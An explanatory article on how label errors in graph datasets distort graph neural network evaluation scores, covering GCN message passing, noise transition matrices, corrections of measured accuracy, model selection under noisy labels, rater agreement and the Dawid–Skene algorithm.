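# Graph neural networks and unreliable labels: why a classification score can overstate stability

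## Graph neural networks, their labels and their scores

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes might be scientific papers joined by citations, products joined when shoppers buy them together, or the atoms of a molecule joined by bonds. Each node usually also has features, a list of numbers that describe it, such as how often certain words occur in a paper. A GNN uses both the features and the edges to make a prediction, most often of a class, such as a paper's research field.

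Researchers evaluate a graph neural network by comparing its predictions with recorded labels, and they usually report the result as a single score, such as 81.5% accuracy. People or rules assigned those labels, and some are wrong or debatable. The score therefore depends on the labels as well as the model, and it can look much steadier than the individual predictions behind it.

### One message-passing step

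Most GNNs work by message passing, in which each node updates its own list of numbers (its representation) using those of its neighbours. Ju, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world*, split the step into two operations, one that aggregates the neighbours' representations and one that combines the result with the node's own. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the best-known version, the graph convolutional network (GCN). For a single node *i*, its step is

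$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j W\right)$$

The sum runs over the neighbours of *i* and over *i* itself, because a GCN treats every node as linked to itself. The vector $h_j$ is the current representation of node *j*, and $d_j$ is its degree (its number of links, including the self-link). $W$ is a table of weights that the model learns in training. The non-linear function σ, here ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

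PubMed is a standard test graph of 19,717 papers about diabetes, with citations as edges. *GNN-as-Judge* (2026) lists its three classes as experimentally induced diabetes, type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes. Suppose a paper *v* has three neighbours, and two numbers describe each paper instead of the actual 500: how often it mentions "autoimmune" and how often it mentions "obesity".

| Node | Features | Degree, with self-link | Weight in the sum | Contribution |
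| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *v* itself | (2, 0) | 4 | 1/√(4·4) = 1/4 | (0.5, 0) |
| Neighbour *a* | (0, 4) | 4 | 1/4 | (0, 1) |
| Neighbour *b* | (2, 2) | 4 | 1/4 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Neighbour *c* | (0, 8) | 16 | 1/√(4·16) = 1/8 | (0, 1) |
| Sum | | | | (1, 2.5) |

Neighbour *c* mentions obesity twice as often as *a*, but both contribute the same amount because *c* has many links and the formula therefore gives it less weight. If the weight table $W$ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), the first output is 1·1 + 2.5·(−1) = −1.5, and the second is 1·(−1) + 2.5·2 = 4. After ReLU, the new representation of *v* is (0, 4).

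Without neighbours, the same weights would have turned *v*'s own features (2, 0) into (2, 0). If the first output corresponds to type 1 and the second to type 2, the citations have moved this paper from type 1 to type 2, although its own text mentions only "autoimmune". Kipf and Welling apply two such steps, which also brings in neighbours of neighbours, and then convert the result into a probability for each class. Training adjusts the weights to give the labelled nodes high probabilities for their recorded classes. Unlabelled nodes don't contribute to the training objective, but their features and edges still enter the sums.

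### Classifying nodes and classifying whole graphs

The PubMed task is node classification, in which the model receives one large graph with labels on a small share of its nodes and predicts a class for each of the rest. In graph classification, the model receives many separate graphs and predicts one class for each. This requires an extra operation, the readout, which merges all of a graph's node representations into one vector, for example by averaging them. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a widely used collection of test data, includes both kinds of task. Its ogbn-arxiv dataset is a single citation graph of 169,343 computer science papers, while ogbg-molhiv consists of 41,127 molecules with about 25 atoms each.

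The difference between classifying nodes and classifying whole graphs matters when labels are unreliable. A test paper in a citation graph may cite a training paper whose label is wrong, but no edge connects one molecule to another. Most research on label errors in graphs has dealt with node classification.

Averaging over neighbours helps when linked nodes tend to share a class, a property called homophily. The simplest measure of homophily is the share of edges whose two ends have the same label, which *Label-Enhanced Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Node Classification* (2022) puts at about 0.66 for ogbn-arxiv. Another measure uses the share of each node's neighbours that belong to its class. On that measure, *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.81 for the citation graph Cora-ML and 0.07 for Texas, a small graph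 of web pages. Graphs with little homophily, like Texas, are called heterophilic. Both measures use the recorded labels, so label errors distort them too.

### How researchers produce a score

The standard test divides the nodes into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training labels, and researchers use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. A wrong validation label therefore doesn't affect the weights directly, but it can change which version of the model researchers keep. Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled nodes per class, with 500 nodes for validation and 1,000 for testing. On PubMed, that comes to 60 training labels, covering about 0.3% of its nodes, so one wrong label is 1.7% of the training labels.

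*Open Graph Benchmark* splits arXiv papers by date rather than at random, using those published up to 2017 for training, those from 2018 for validation and later ones for testing. Someone classifying new papers would also have to train a model on older ones. A GCN had 71.7% accuracy on this split and 73.5% on a random split of the same proportions.

Accuracy is the share of test nodes whose predicted label matches the recorded one. It misleads when classes differ a lot in size. If 2% of accounts are fraudulent, a model that always predicts "honest" has 98% accuracy. F1 corrects for this. For a given class, it is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of nodes predicted to be in the class that have that label) and recall (the share of nodes with that label that the model found). The fraud class in this example would get an F1 of zero. Researchers often average F1 over all classes. This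 makes the score sensitive to a few labels, because in a class with 20 test nodes, two wrong labels can move recall by ten percentage points.

A published score is normally the mean of repeated runs, often ten, followed by ± and the standard deviation. The runs differ in their random starting weights and sometimes also in the split, and readers need to know which. On Cora, another citation graph, Kipf and Welling report a mean of 81.5% over 100 runs on one fixed split. Over ten random splits they report 80.1 ± 0.5, but the 0.5 is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean. The standard deviation across splits would be about three times as large, roughly 1.6 points.

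Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, measured how much the split matters. They trained several models on eight datasets, using 100 random splits and 20 random starts on each split. The GCN scored 81.5 ± 1.3 on Cora, which fits the estimate above. They also compared the usual fixed split with one random split of the same size. On PubMed the GCN fell from 79.0 ± 0.5 to 69.5 ± 1.0, and on Cora it overtook a model that had beaten it on the usual split. The lower PubMed score was nearly three standard deviations below the 77.8% average in their main experiment, but someone who ran only that split would have seen ± 1.0, with no sign that the score was unusually low.

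Evaluation practice has only partly improved. *GraphBench* (2025) still describes the field's evaluation protocols as inconsistent. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) found that, on two of its datasets, near-zero differences between methods changed sign from one data split to another.

### Where the labels come from

In ogbn-arxiv, each paper's label is its primary subject area, which its authors and arXiv's moderators choose by hand. Shchur and colleagues used Amazon's product categories as labels in their co-purchase graphs. In their co-authorship graphs, they labeled each researcher with that person's most active field of study. Labels on social networks often come from what users report about themselves, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) call unreliable in *NoisyGL*. For other datasets, researchers recruit raters, sometimes cheaply through crowdsourcing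 platforms.

Some labels come from an algorithm. Kipf and Welling illustrate their model on a well-known network of 34 karate club members, where a clustering method assigned the four classes from the friendship links. Accuracy there measures how well the model agrees with the clustering method, which starts from the same links, and it would be odd to call a label "wrong" in the way a misfiled paper is.

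### Wrong labels and arguable labels

Label noise means the recorded label differs from the true class. Label ambiguity means competent raters can reasonably disagree about the label, so no single one is plainly right. For example, a paper on using machine learning to speed up databases could be labeled as either machine learning or databases, but a dataset that keeps only the primary category records just one of them as correct.

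Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement and divide its error into parts. Some error comes from the item, as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar does not settle which one can talk. Some comes from the rater, such as one without medical knowledge who always marks a true claim about vitamin D as false. The rest is momentary, as when a tired rater labels the same claim correctly one day and incorrectly another. This model assumes one true label per item, but the paper also gives a version in which the true label may differ between raters, for subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech. Under that version, accuracy against one recorded label measures agreement rather than correctness, because the label reflects only the rater who recorded it.

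*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors from legitimate variation by the reason behind a label. Carelessness, misread instructions and interface faults produce errors, while real ambiguity in the task produces variation that nobody can or should remove. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing why a rater chose a label, and a dataset with one label per node doesn't record that. There is also no agreed theory of what separates an error from a hard case. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) called for theoretical work on this question, and *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of language data, found that the theory was still missing.

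Kim and colleagues asked a language model to label the books in a graph of history books. The model labelled *Islam: A Concise Introduction* "Middle East", but the book's recorded category is "World". They count the model's choice as a mislabelling, as the benchmark requires, though a librarian might well defend it.

### Describing noise in numbers

The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. A transition matrix also shows which classes the wrong labels go to. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an item of true class *i* is labeled *j*. The two patterns that researchers most often inject are uniform noise, which spreads the errors evenly over all other classes, and pair noise, which sends all of a class's errors to one fixed partner class. For PubMed's three classes and a noise rate of 30%, the matrices are as follows.

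| Noise | True class | Recorded as induced | Recorded as type 1 | Recorded as type 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | Induced | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Uniform | Type 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Uniform | Type 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pair | Induced | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Pair | Type 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Pair | Type 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

*A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution* (Kumar and Hemachandra, 2026) uses this layout for any number of classes. The usual motive for pair noise is that people confuse similar classes, but in practice each class is paired with the next one in the list, whether or not the two are alike. Pair noise has a natural limit at 50%, because above that most type 1 papers are labelled "type 2". With uniform noise over three classes, the correct label remains the most common until the noise reaches two thirds.

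At a "30% noise rate", the share of labels actually changed can differ from 30%. Wang and colleagues draw each noisy label at random from the matrix, so on Cora, with 140 training labels, that share will vary by about four points either way from run to run. Kim and colleagues instead fix the number of wrong labels in advance.

In both patterns, every item in a class has the same chance of getting a wrong label. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance varies from item to item. Suppose that half of the type 2 papers are clear cases with a 5% chance of a wrong label, and the other half discuss both types and have a 55% chance. The noise rate is still 30%, and if all the errors go to one class, the type 2 row of the matrix is identical to the one for pair noise. But 11 out of 12 wrong labels are on the papers that discuss both types, which the matrix doesn't show because it averages over the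 whole class. Kim and colleagues generate instance-dependent noise by making an error more likely where a node's label differs from those of its neighbours, where its features are atypical of its class, or where a trained GNN classifies it with low confidence. They also use a language model to label the text.

### Three meanings of a stable score

Suppose a GCN has 81.5 ± 0.5% accuracy on a benchmark. "Stable" could refer to at least three properties of this result, and the ± 0.5% doesn't fully measure any of them.

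A graph neural network's classification score might change if somebody corrected the test labels. Researchers compute measured accuracy, the share of predictions that match the recorded labels, but they would like to know true accuracy, the share that match the true classes. Even experiments on label noise often leave the difference between the two unknown. Wang and colleagues corrupt the training and validation labels and keep what they call a clean test set, but that set uses the labels that came with the dataset, and auditors have found errors in the labels of popular benchmarks. Repeating the run does not reveal the difference, because every run uses the same test labels.

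A separate question is whether the score would hold if the training labels were somewhat different. Other raters might have disagreed with the labels of ten of the 140 papers, or the researchers might have drawn another 140 papers. The results of Shchur and colleagues apply to the second case, where the selection of nodes changes but each node's label doesn't. They give reason to expect that the score might not hold in the first case either, but they don't measure it.

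A classification score also doesn't show whether the same items would get the same class after retraining. Shchur and colleagues found that GAT, a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fell below 40% accuracy in 138 of 2,000 runs on a graph of Amazon products, although its median score was close to the other models'. Failures like these raise the standard deviation of the accuracy, but disagreement between runs may not. Two runs with 80% accuracy have a standard deviation of zero, but they may make their mistakes on different nodes. Their prediction disagreement, the share of items they classify differently, could be anything from zero to 40%. This may not matter much to somebody who only wants to compare two architectures, but it matters more than average accuracy to a person whose account the model flags as fraudulent in one run and clears in the next.

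A model can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, a model that always predicts "type 2" is consistent across retraining and unaffected by small changes to the training labels, but it is a bad classifier.

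## Theory: what label errors do to a measured score

A wrong test label can raise or lower a measured score. If a GNN predicts the true class of a mislabelled paper, its correct answer counts as a mistake. If it predicts the same wrong class that the rater recorded, its mistake counts as correct. Measured accuracy is too low when the first case is more common than the second, and too high when the second is more common.

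The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines test accuracy on clean examples, so in theory label errors don't affect the score. But when a citation graph has one recorded label per paper, researchers usually can't tell which examples are clean.

### Label errors unrelated to the model's errors

Call the true accuracy *A*, the measured accuracy *M*, the number of classes *K* and the noise rate of the test labels *e*. Assume that every recorded label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, whatever the paper and whatever the model predicts, and that wrong labels spread evenly over the other *K* − 1 classes. A prediction can then match the recorded label in two ways:

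- The model and the label are both right, with probability *A*(1 − *e*).
- The model and the label are both wrong and happen to agree on the same wrong class, with probability (1 − *A*)*e*/(*K* − 1).

Adding the two gives

$$M = A(1-e) + \frac{(1-A)\,e}{K-1}$$

Suppose 7% of the test labels in a three-class graph like PubMed are wrong, and a GNN has a true accuracy of 90%. The GNN and the label are both correct on 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.837 of the papers, and they agree on the same wrong class on 0.10 × 0.07 / 2 = 0.0035, so the measured accuracy is about 84%. The GNN is wrong on 10% of the papers but appears to be wrong on about 16%.

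A perfect classifier would score only 1 − *e*, here 93%, because every mislabelled paper would count as an error. The noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. With these numbers, each point of true accuracy adds only 0.895 points to the measured score, so a two-point lead shrinks to about 1.8 points. The order of the models stays the same as long as the correct label is the most common one.

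Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derived an equivalent formula for error rates and checked it on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They applied uniform noise to 36% of the labels, trained a neural network and compared its accuracy on noisy and clean labels after each pass through the data. The paired accuracies fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

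The ceiling that label errors put on a measured score matters most for very good models. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) point out in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that spam labels from user feedback have higher error rates than the best spam filters. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.4% would have a measured error rate of about 2.4%. A filter with half as many errors would still measure about 2.2%, because most of the measured error comes from the labels.

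Anyone who knows *e* can also solve the formula for *A*. Lam and Stork (2003) used this idea in an early paper on the subject, *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*. They assumed a known mislabelling rate and a classifier that is statistically independent of the labeller. Randall and Heisenberg (2026), in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels*, quote their example of a classifier with a true error rate of 6%, whose measured error rate is 15% higher in relative terms, or about 6.9%, when 1% of the test labels are wrong.

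Lam and Stork also calculated how many noisy test labels are worth one clean label. With the PubMed-like numbers above, the ratio is about 1.9, so cheap noisy labels can be worth buying. But this assumes that the noise rate is known. If a GNN scores 84.05%, its corrected accuracy is 88.2% for a noise rate of 5%, 90% for 7% and 93.0% for 10%. Each point of error in the guessed noise rate changes the corrected accuracy by nearly a point. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) similarly objects that the ratio depends on the noise rate and the model's true error rate, both unknown in practice.

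Label errors can lower the score for a single class far more than they lower accuracy. If 200 of 10,000 accounts are fraudulent and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, 190 fraudulent accounts and 490 honest ones are labeled as fraudulent. A model that is right on 85% of each class flags about 235 of these 680 accounts, so its measured recall is 35% although its true recall is 85%. Its measured accuracy falls by only 3.5 points. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), a simulation study about maps made from satellite images, found the same pattern. For a classifier that was right 85% of the time, measured recall fell to 15% when the class was very rare, even with highly accurate reference labels.

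### Label errors that coincide with the model's errors

The independence assumption is often hard to defend. A rater reads the abstract, and a GNN uses its word counts along with citations, so a misleading abstract could lead both to the wrong class.

Even without the assumption, *M* and *A* can differ by at most *e*. On a correctly labelled paper, matching the label is the same as matching the true class, so only the mislabelled papers can create a difference. The table shows three models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, tested on 1,000 papers of which 70 have wrong labels.

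| Prediction on the 70 mislabelled papers | Matches among the 930 correct labels | Matches among the 70 wrong labels | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the true class | 830 | 0 | 83.0% |
| Errors independent of the label errors | 837 | 3.5 on average | 84.05% |
| Always the recorded wrong class | 900 | 70 | 97.0% |

When a model's errors are independent of the label errors, its measured score is very close to the lowest possible for its true accuracy. Independence is therefore not a neutral assumption, and correcting a score with the formula gives nearly the highest true accuracy that the score allows. In contrast, a model that reproduces every recorded label, including all the raters' mistakes, scores 100% with a true accuracy of only 1 − *e*, or 93%.

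Whether label errors raise or lower a measured score depends on how the labels were made. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* suggests that label errors may be independent of the classifier's errors when people label the land by visiting it, and correlated with them when people label it from images similar to the classifier's. In one of its scenarios, based on real error estimates for a water map, correlated errors raised the measured recall from 85% to nearly 89%, even though the reference data were very good. *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* found that the same 10% error in the reference data caused recall to be underestimated by 18.5% if the errors were independent and overestimated by 12.3% if they were correlated.

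Randall and Heisenberg describe a case where label errors made a model's score too low. Annotators of a 2023 flood in Italy left out areas that clouds hid in the satellite image. A model that used rainfall and terrain predicted flooding under the clouds, probably correctly, but the comparison counted those predictions as false alarms. This was part of the reason the model's measured precision was only 0.52.

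*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) warns of the opposite, that noisy labels can lead to overly complex models whose scores against noisy labels substantially overstate their accuracy on clean data. But on separate test papers, label errors raise the score only if they follow a pattern that the model can learn and that also occurs in the test labels. A model that memorizes random errors in its training labels gains nothing, because random errors in the test labels can't be predicted.

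Label errors can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model reproduces all 70 wrong labels and matches 860 of the 930 correct ones. Its measured accuracy is 93% and its true accuracy is 86%. A second model predicts the true class for all 70 mislabelled papers and matches 800 of the correct labels, so its measured accuracy is 80% and its true accuracy is 87%. The first model scores 13 points higher although it is less accurate. Since each score can be off by *e*, in opposite directions, a reversal is possible whenever the measured gap is below 2*e*, here 14 points. Many published comparisons between GNNs are decided by a gap of one or two points, so even a noise rate of 1% could matter.

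This is a worst case, and real models usually share many of their mistakes. If two models predict the same class for a paper, its label affects both scores equally, whether or not the label is right. Finding out which model is truly better on a test set therefore only requires relabelling the papers on which they disagree. Reversals do happen, though. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports cases in which smaller image models overtook larger ones on corrected labels once mislabelled examples made up a somewhat larger share of the test set.

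### When the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones

Researchers often care less about the exact accuracy than about choosing the right model. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones, given three conditions:

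- The noise is class-conditional, which means that the probability of each recorded label depends only on the true class and not on anything else about the item.
- For every true class, the correct label is more likely than any other single label.
- The set of classifiers to choose from includes a perfect one, which predicts the true class of essentially every item.

Under these conditions the perfect classifier has the highest noisy accuracy, 1 − *e*, and any classifier that comes close to this maximum also comes close to 100% true accuracy. The paper includes a bound on how close:

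$$1 - A \le \frac{(1-e) - M}{d}$$

Here *d* is the smallest difference in any row of the transition matrix between the probability of the correct label and that of any other label. With 30% pair noise on PubMed's three classes, the maximum score is 70% and *d* is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A model that scores 66% therefore has a true accuracy of at least 90%. The result concerns expected accuracy over the whole distribution of items, so a small test set adds uncertainty.

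The theorem requires a perfect classifier and explicitly excludes cases where competent raters can reasonably disagree, because there the features don't settle the class. In practice, all the candidates are imperfect, and the theorem doesn't rank imperfect models against one another. Suppose that, under the same 30% pair noise, one model is wrong on 10% of the papers in each class and always chooses the class to which the noise sends that class's labels. Its measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 66%. Another model is wrong on only 8% but always chooses the remaining class, which the noise never assigns to those papers. It scores 0.92 × 0.70 = 64.4%. The less accurate model scores higher, although the noise satisfies both of the theorem's conditions on noise.

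Toner and Storkey proved that uniform noise is the only kind of label noise for which the best model on noisy labels is always the best on clean ones, for any set of models and any data. The noise rate must also be low enough that the most likely label stays the same. In one of their examples, with 42% pair noise, they used noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen tree's accuracy on clean labels was 18% below that of the best tree.

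Realistic noise also tends to be instance-dependent, which violates the class-conditional assumption. In the earlier example of type 2 diabetes papers, the chance of a wrong label was 5% for the clear half and 55% for the half that discuss both types. If all the wrong labels are "type 1", a perfect model matches 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70% of the labels. A model that gets the clear half right but calls the other half "type 1" matches 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 75%, although it is wrong on half of the class.

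The same five researchers tested the class-conditional assumption on real data in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020). They used Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images in 14 classes, many of them mislabelled. They trained an image network on half of the images and measured its error against the noisy labels of the other half. If the noise depended only on the true class, no model could be expected to have an error rate below 38%, according to a transition matrix that the dataset's creators had estimated from relabelled images. The network's error rate was 16%. The researchers calculated that the probability of this result under class-conditional noise was below 10 to the power of −21,250. This calculation treats the estimated matrix as exact, but errors in the estimate are unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

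The measured accuracy of 84% is far above the 62% ceiling, so at least 22 points of it must come from images where the network matched a wrong label. In a rough check in the companion paper on the accuracy metric, the same type of network, trained on the full million noisy images, had an accuracy of about 68% on a test set with clean labels. The training runs differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the score on noisy labels overstates accuracy by about 15 points.

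In many experiments, choosing models on noisy labels works better than this theory suggests. Toner and Storkey used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training, across ten noisy image datasets and six training objectives. In 93% of the settings, the result was as good as with clean validation labels or within the margin of error. The results differed once the noise was strong enough to change the most likely label. On Clothing1M, Chen and colleagues got 69.1% clean test accuracy when they picked the stopping point with noisy labels and 69.0% with clean ones.

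*All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) found much less reassuring results when choosing among different models. In all 18 collections of models, the one that looked best on noisy substitute labels was worse than the true best, by 1 to 16 percentage points. These studies used different labels, so their results aren't directly comparable. But one plausible explanation is that successive versions of one network make similar mistakes, so label errors affect their scores similarly, while separately built models differ more in which label errors they match. If so, noisy labels are safer for deciding when to stop training a GNN than for comparing two architectures.

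### Why the ± figure misses label error

Suppose a paper reports a GNN's accuracy as 87.0 ± 0.5% over ten runs on a fixed split, with 1,000 test nodes. If 70 of the test labels are wrong, the same 70 are wrong in every run. Averaging over a hundred runs would make the mean more precise but would not remove the error those labels cause.

The standard deviation also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test nodes. For 1,000 randomly chosen nodes and a score of 87%, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000), or about 1.1 points, so a 95% confidence interval is about ± 2 points, four times the reported figure. Using many random splits, as Shchur and colleagues did, includes some of this variation in the ± but not the label error, because every split uses the same recorded labels.

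If 7% of the labels are wrong, the true accuracy on these 1,000 nodes could be from 80% to 94%. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors and spread evenly over three classes, the true accuracy is about 93%. Ten times as many test nodes would reduce the sampling error to about ± 0.7 points, but the 14-point range would stay the same. Label errors can therefore be the main source of uncertainty in a score on a large benchmark, even when the noise rate is low.

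Chen and colleagues' guarantee for small noisy validation sets has the same limitation. They show that with 1,000 noisy labels, there is at least a 99% chance that the observed accuracy is no more than 4.8 points above the accuracy on unlimited data with the same kind of label errors. Relating that accuracy to true accuracy still depends on the theorem and its conditions.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* found that accuracy on small sets with noisy labels correlated only weakly with accuracy on a clean test set. Graph benchmarks often use small validation sets, such as the 500 nodes in Kipf and Welling's setup.

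### Estimating and bounding accuracy without reliable labels

Later work has tried to improve on a single correction for a known noise rate. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) starts with an estimate of how often each labeller confuses each pair of classes. It then combines the labels with the model's own predictions to calculate a probability distribution for accuracy and, for binary tasks, also for precision, recall and F1. The resulting interval reflects uncertainty about the labels, which the usual ± does not.

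Su's method can handle labellers who tend to make the same mistakes, but it treats the model's predictions as independent of the labels once the true class is fixed. It therefore can't detect a GNN that has learned the labellers' mistakes, which is the case where a score is most likely to be too high. Lam and Stork had already derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate when the classifier and the labeller are not independent.

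*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) also drops that independence assumption. It studies models trained on weak labels, which come from cheap sources such as crowdsourcing or simple rules. In this setting, one can estimate how the weak labels relate to the items and how likely each true class is for a given combination of weak labels. These estimates don't determine how the model's predictions relate to the true classes, so even unlimited data wouldn't give a single value for the accuracy. The method searches the joint distributions that fit the estimates for the lowest and highest possible accuracy, and does the same for precision, recall and F1.

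With one label per node, this gives the same range as before. If, in each class, the model matches 87% of the labels and 93% of the labels are right, its accuracy is between 0.87 + 0.93 − 1 = 80% and 0.87 + 0.07 = 94%. The range narrows when there are several labels per node, because some combinations of labels leave little doubt about the true class. If the raters' unanimous labels are 99% reliable, the model's accuracy on those nodes is within one percentage point of its measured score there.

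Maia Polo and colleagues report that their bounds are often tight enough to choose between models. The weak point is the estimate of how likely each true class is for a given set of ratings. Without true labels, this estimate comes from a statistical model that makes assumptions about how the raters err. If several raters share a misconception, the model may treat their agreement as strong evidence, and the resulting interval could be narrow and wrong.

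## Studies with several raters per item

Every correction in the theory needs an estimate of how often the labels are wrong, and a single set of labels doesn't directly provide one. The obvious remedy is to have several people label the same items. If two raters call a PubMed paper "type 1" and a third calls it "type 2", either someone made a mistake or the paper has no single right label.

Having several raters per item also helps separate the sources of error that Chew and colleagues describe. If many raters split on an item, the item is probably hard. If one rater often disagrees with the others, that person probably has less skill or a different standard. To find momentary lapses, researchers have to ask the same person twice, and few datasets include such a check.

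### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters, A and B, label the same 100 PubMed papers.

| | B: induced | B: type 1 | B: type 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: induced | 18 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A: type 1 | 1 | 24 | 5 | 30 |
| A: type 2 | 1 | 5 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 18 + 24 + 44 = 86 papers, but some of this agreement could be luck. Both raters choose "type 2" half of the time, so they would both choose it on 25% of the papers even if they labelled at random. Adding 4% for "induced" and 9% for "type 1" gives a chance agreement of 38%. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

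$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.38}{1 - 0.38} \approx 0.77$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one class is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 20 of 1,000 accounts as fraudulent, and both flag 10 of the same accounts. They agree on 98% of the accounts, but they would be expected to agree on 96.1% by chance, so kappa is only 0.49.

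Kappa compares two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool, whatever the item. For ordered classes, researchers can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a distant one. On the 100 papers, alpha is 0.78, almost the same as kappa.

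Real values are often much lower. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), 62 people gave 66,604 ratings to responses from an AI tutor, and alpha across all the rated qualities was 0.359. For a second model it was 0.325. The published results are majority votes on the responses with at least three raters, so a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Experts can disagree too. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger et al., 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in which the average kappa between observers was around 0.5, even though they were examining tissue samples, which doctors treat as the gold standard for diagnosis.

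### Raters can agree and be wrong

Raters can agree on labels that are wrong. If the instructions tell both raters to label every paper that mentions obesity as "type 2", their kappa could be 1 even though they mislabel every type 1 paper that mentions obesity. Raters who discuss difficult cases until they all agree may also settle on a bad rule.

Disagreement between two raters gives a minimum error rate for their labels. If each paper has one true class, at least one rater is wrong on each of the 14 papers where A and B differ, so at least 14 of the 200 labels are wrong, an average error rate of at least 7%. If the raters' errors are independent and spread evenly over the other classes, the estimate is about 7.4%. But if they share misconceptions, the rate could be much higher, because both could also be wrong on any of the 86 papers where they agree. Agreement between two raters is therefore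 not enough to show that a benchmark's labels are good.

### Estimating the true class from three raters

A majority vote, the usual way to combine several labels, gives every rater the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for patient records. Their model estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers.

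The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true class and that each rater has an error table, laid out like a transition matrix. It also assumes that once the true class is fixed, the raters err independently. For an item with labels $l_1, l_2, l_3$, the probability that the true class is *c* is then

$$q(c) \propto p_c \; T_1[c, l_1] \; T_2[c, l_2] \; T_3[c, l_3]$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of items in class *c*, and $T_r[c, l]$ is the probability that rater *r* records *l* when the true class is *c*. The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to sum to 1 over the classes.

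The error tables would be easy to compute from the true classes, and the true classes would be easy to estimate from the error tables, but both are unknown. The solution is to guess one, use it to estimate the other, and keep alternating. Suppose raters A, B and C label 20 papers as type 1 or type 2. The table shows ten of them, and the other ten are the same with the two types swapped.

| Labels from A, B, C | Papers | Majority vote | Share of votes for type 1 | Final Dawid–Skene probability of type 1 |
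| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 | Type 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 1, 1, 2 | 2 | Type 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2 | Type 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1 | Type 2 | 33% | 72% |

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true classes.
2. Compute the error tables from this guess. Rater A differs from the majority on two of the 20 papers, and B and C differ on four each. This makes A right 90% of the time and B and C 80%, for both types.
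3. Use the error tables to recompute the probability of each class. For the paper with labels 1, 2, 2, type 1 gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.018 and type 2 gets 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability of type 1 is 0.018 / 0.050 = 36%.
4. Compute the error tables again, counting this paper as 0.36 of a type 1 paper and 0.64 of a type 2 paper. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, the majority's label is still more probable for the disputed paper. The probability of type 1 then rises to 45%, 49% and 52% over the next three rounds and eventually settles at 72%. The final estimates are that A is right 95% of the time and B and C only 72%. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure", and here it takes four rounds to overturn the majority vote.

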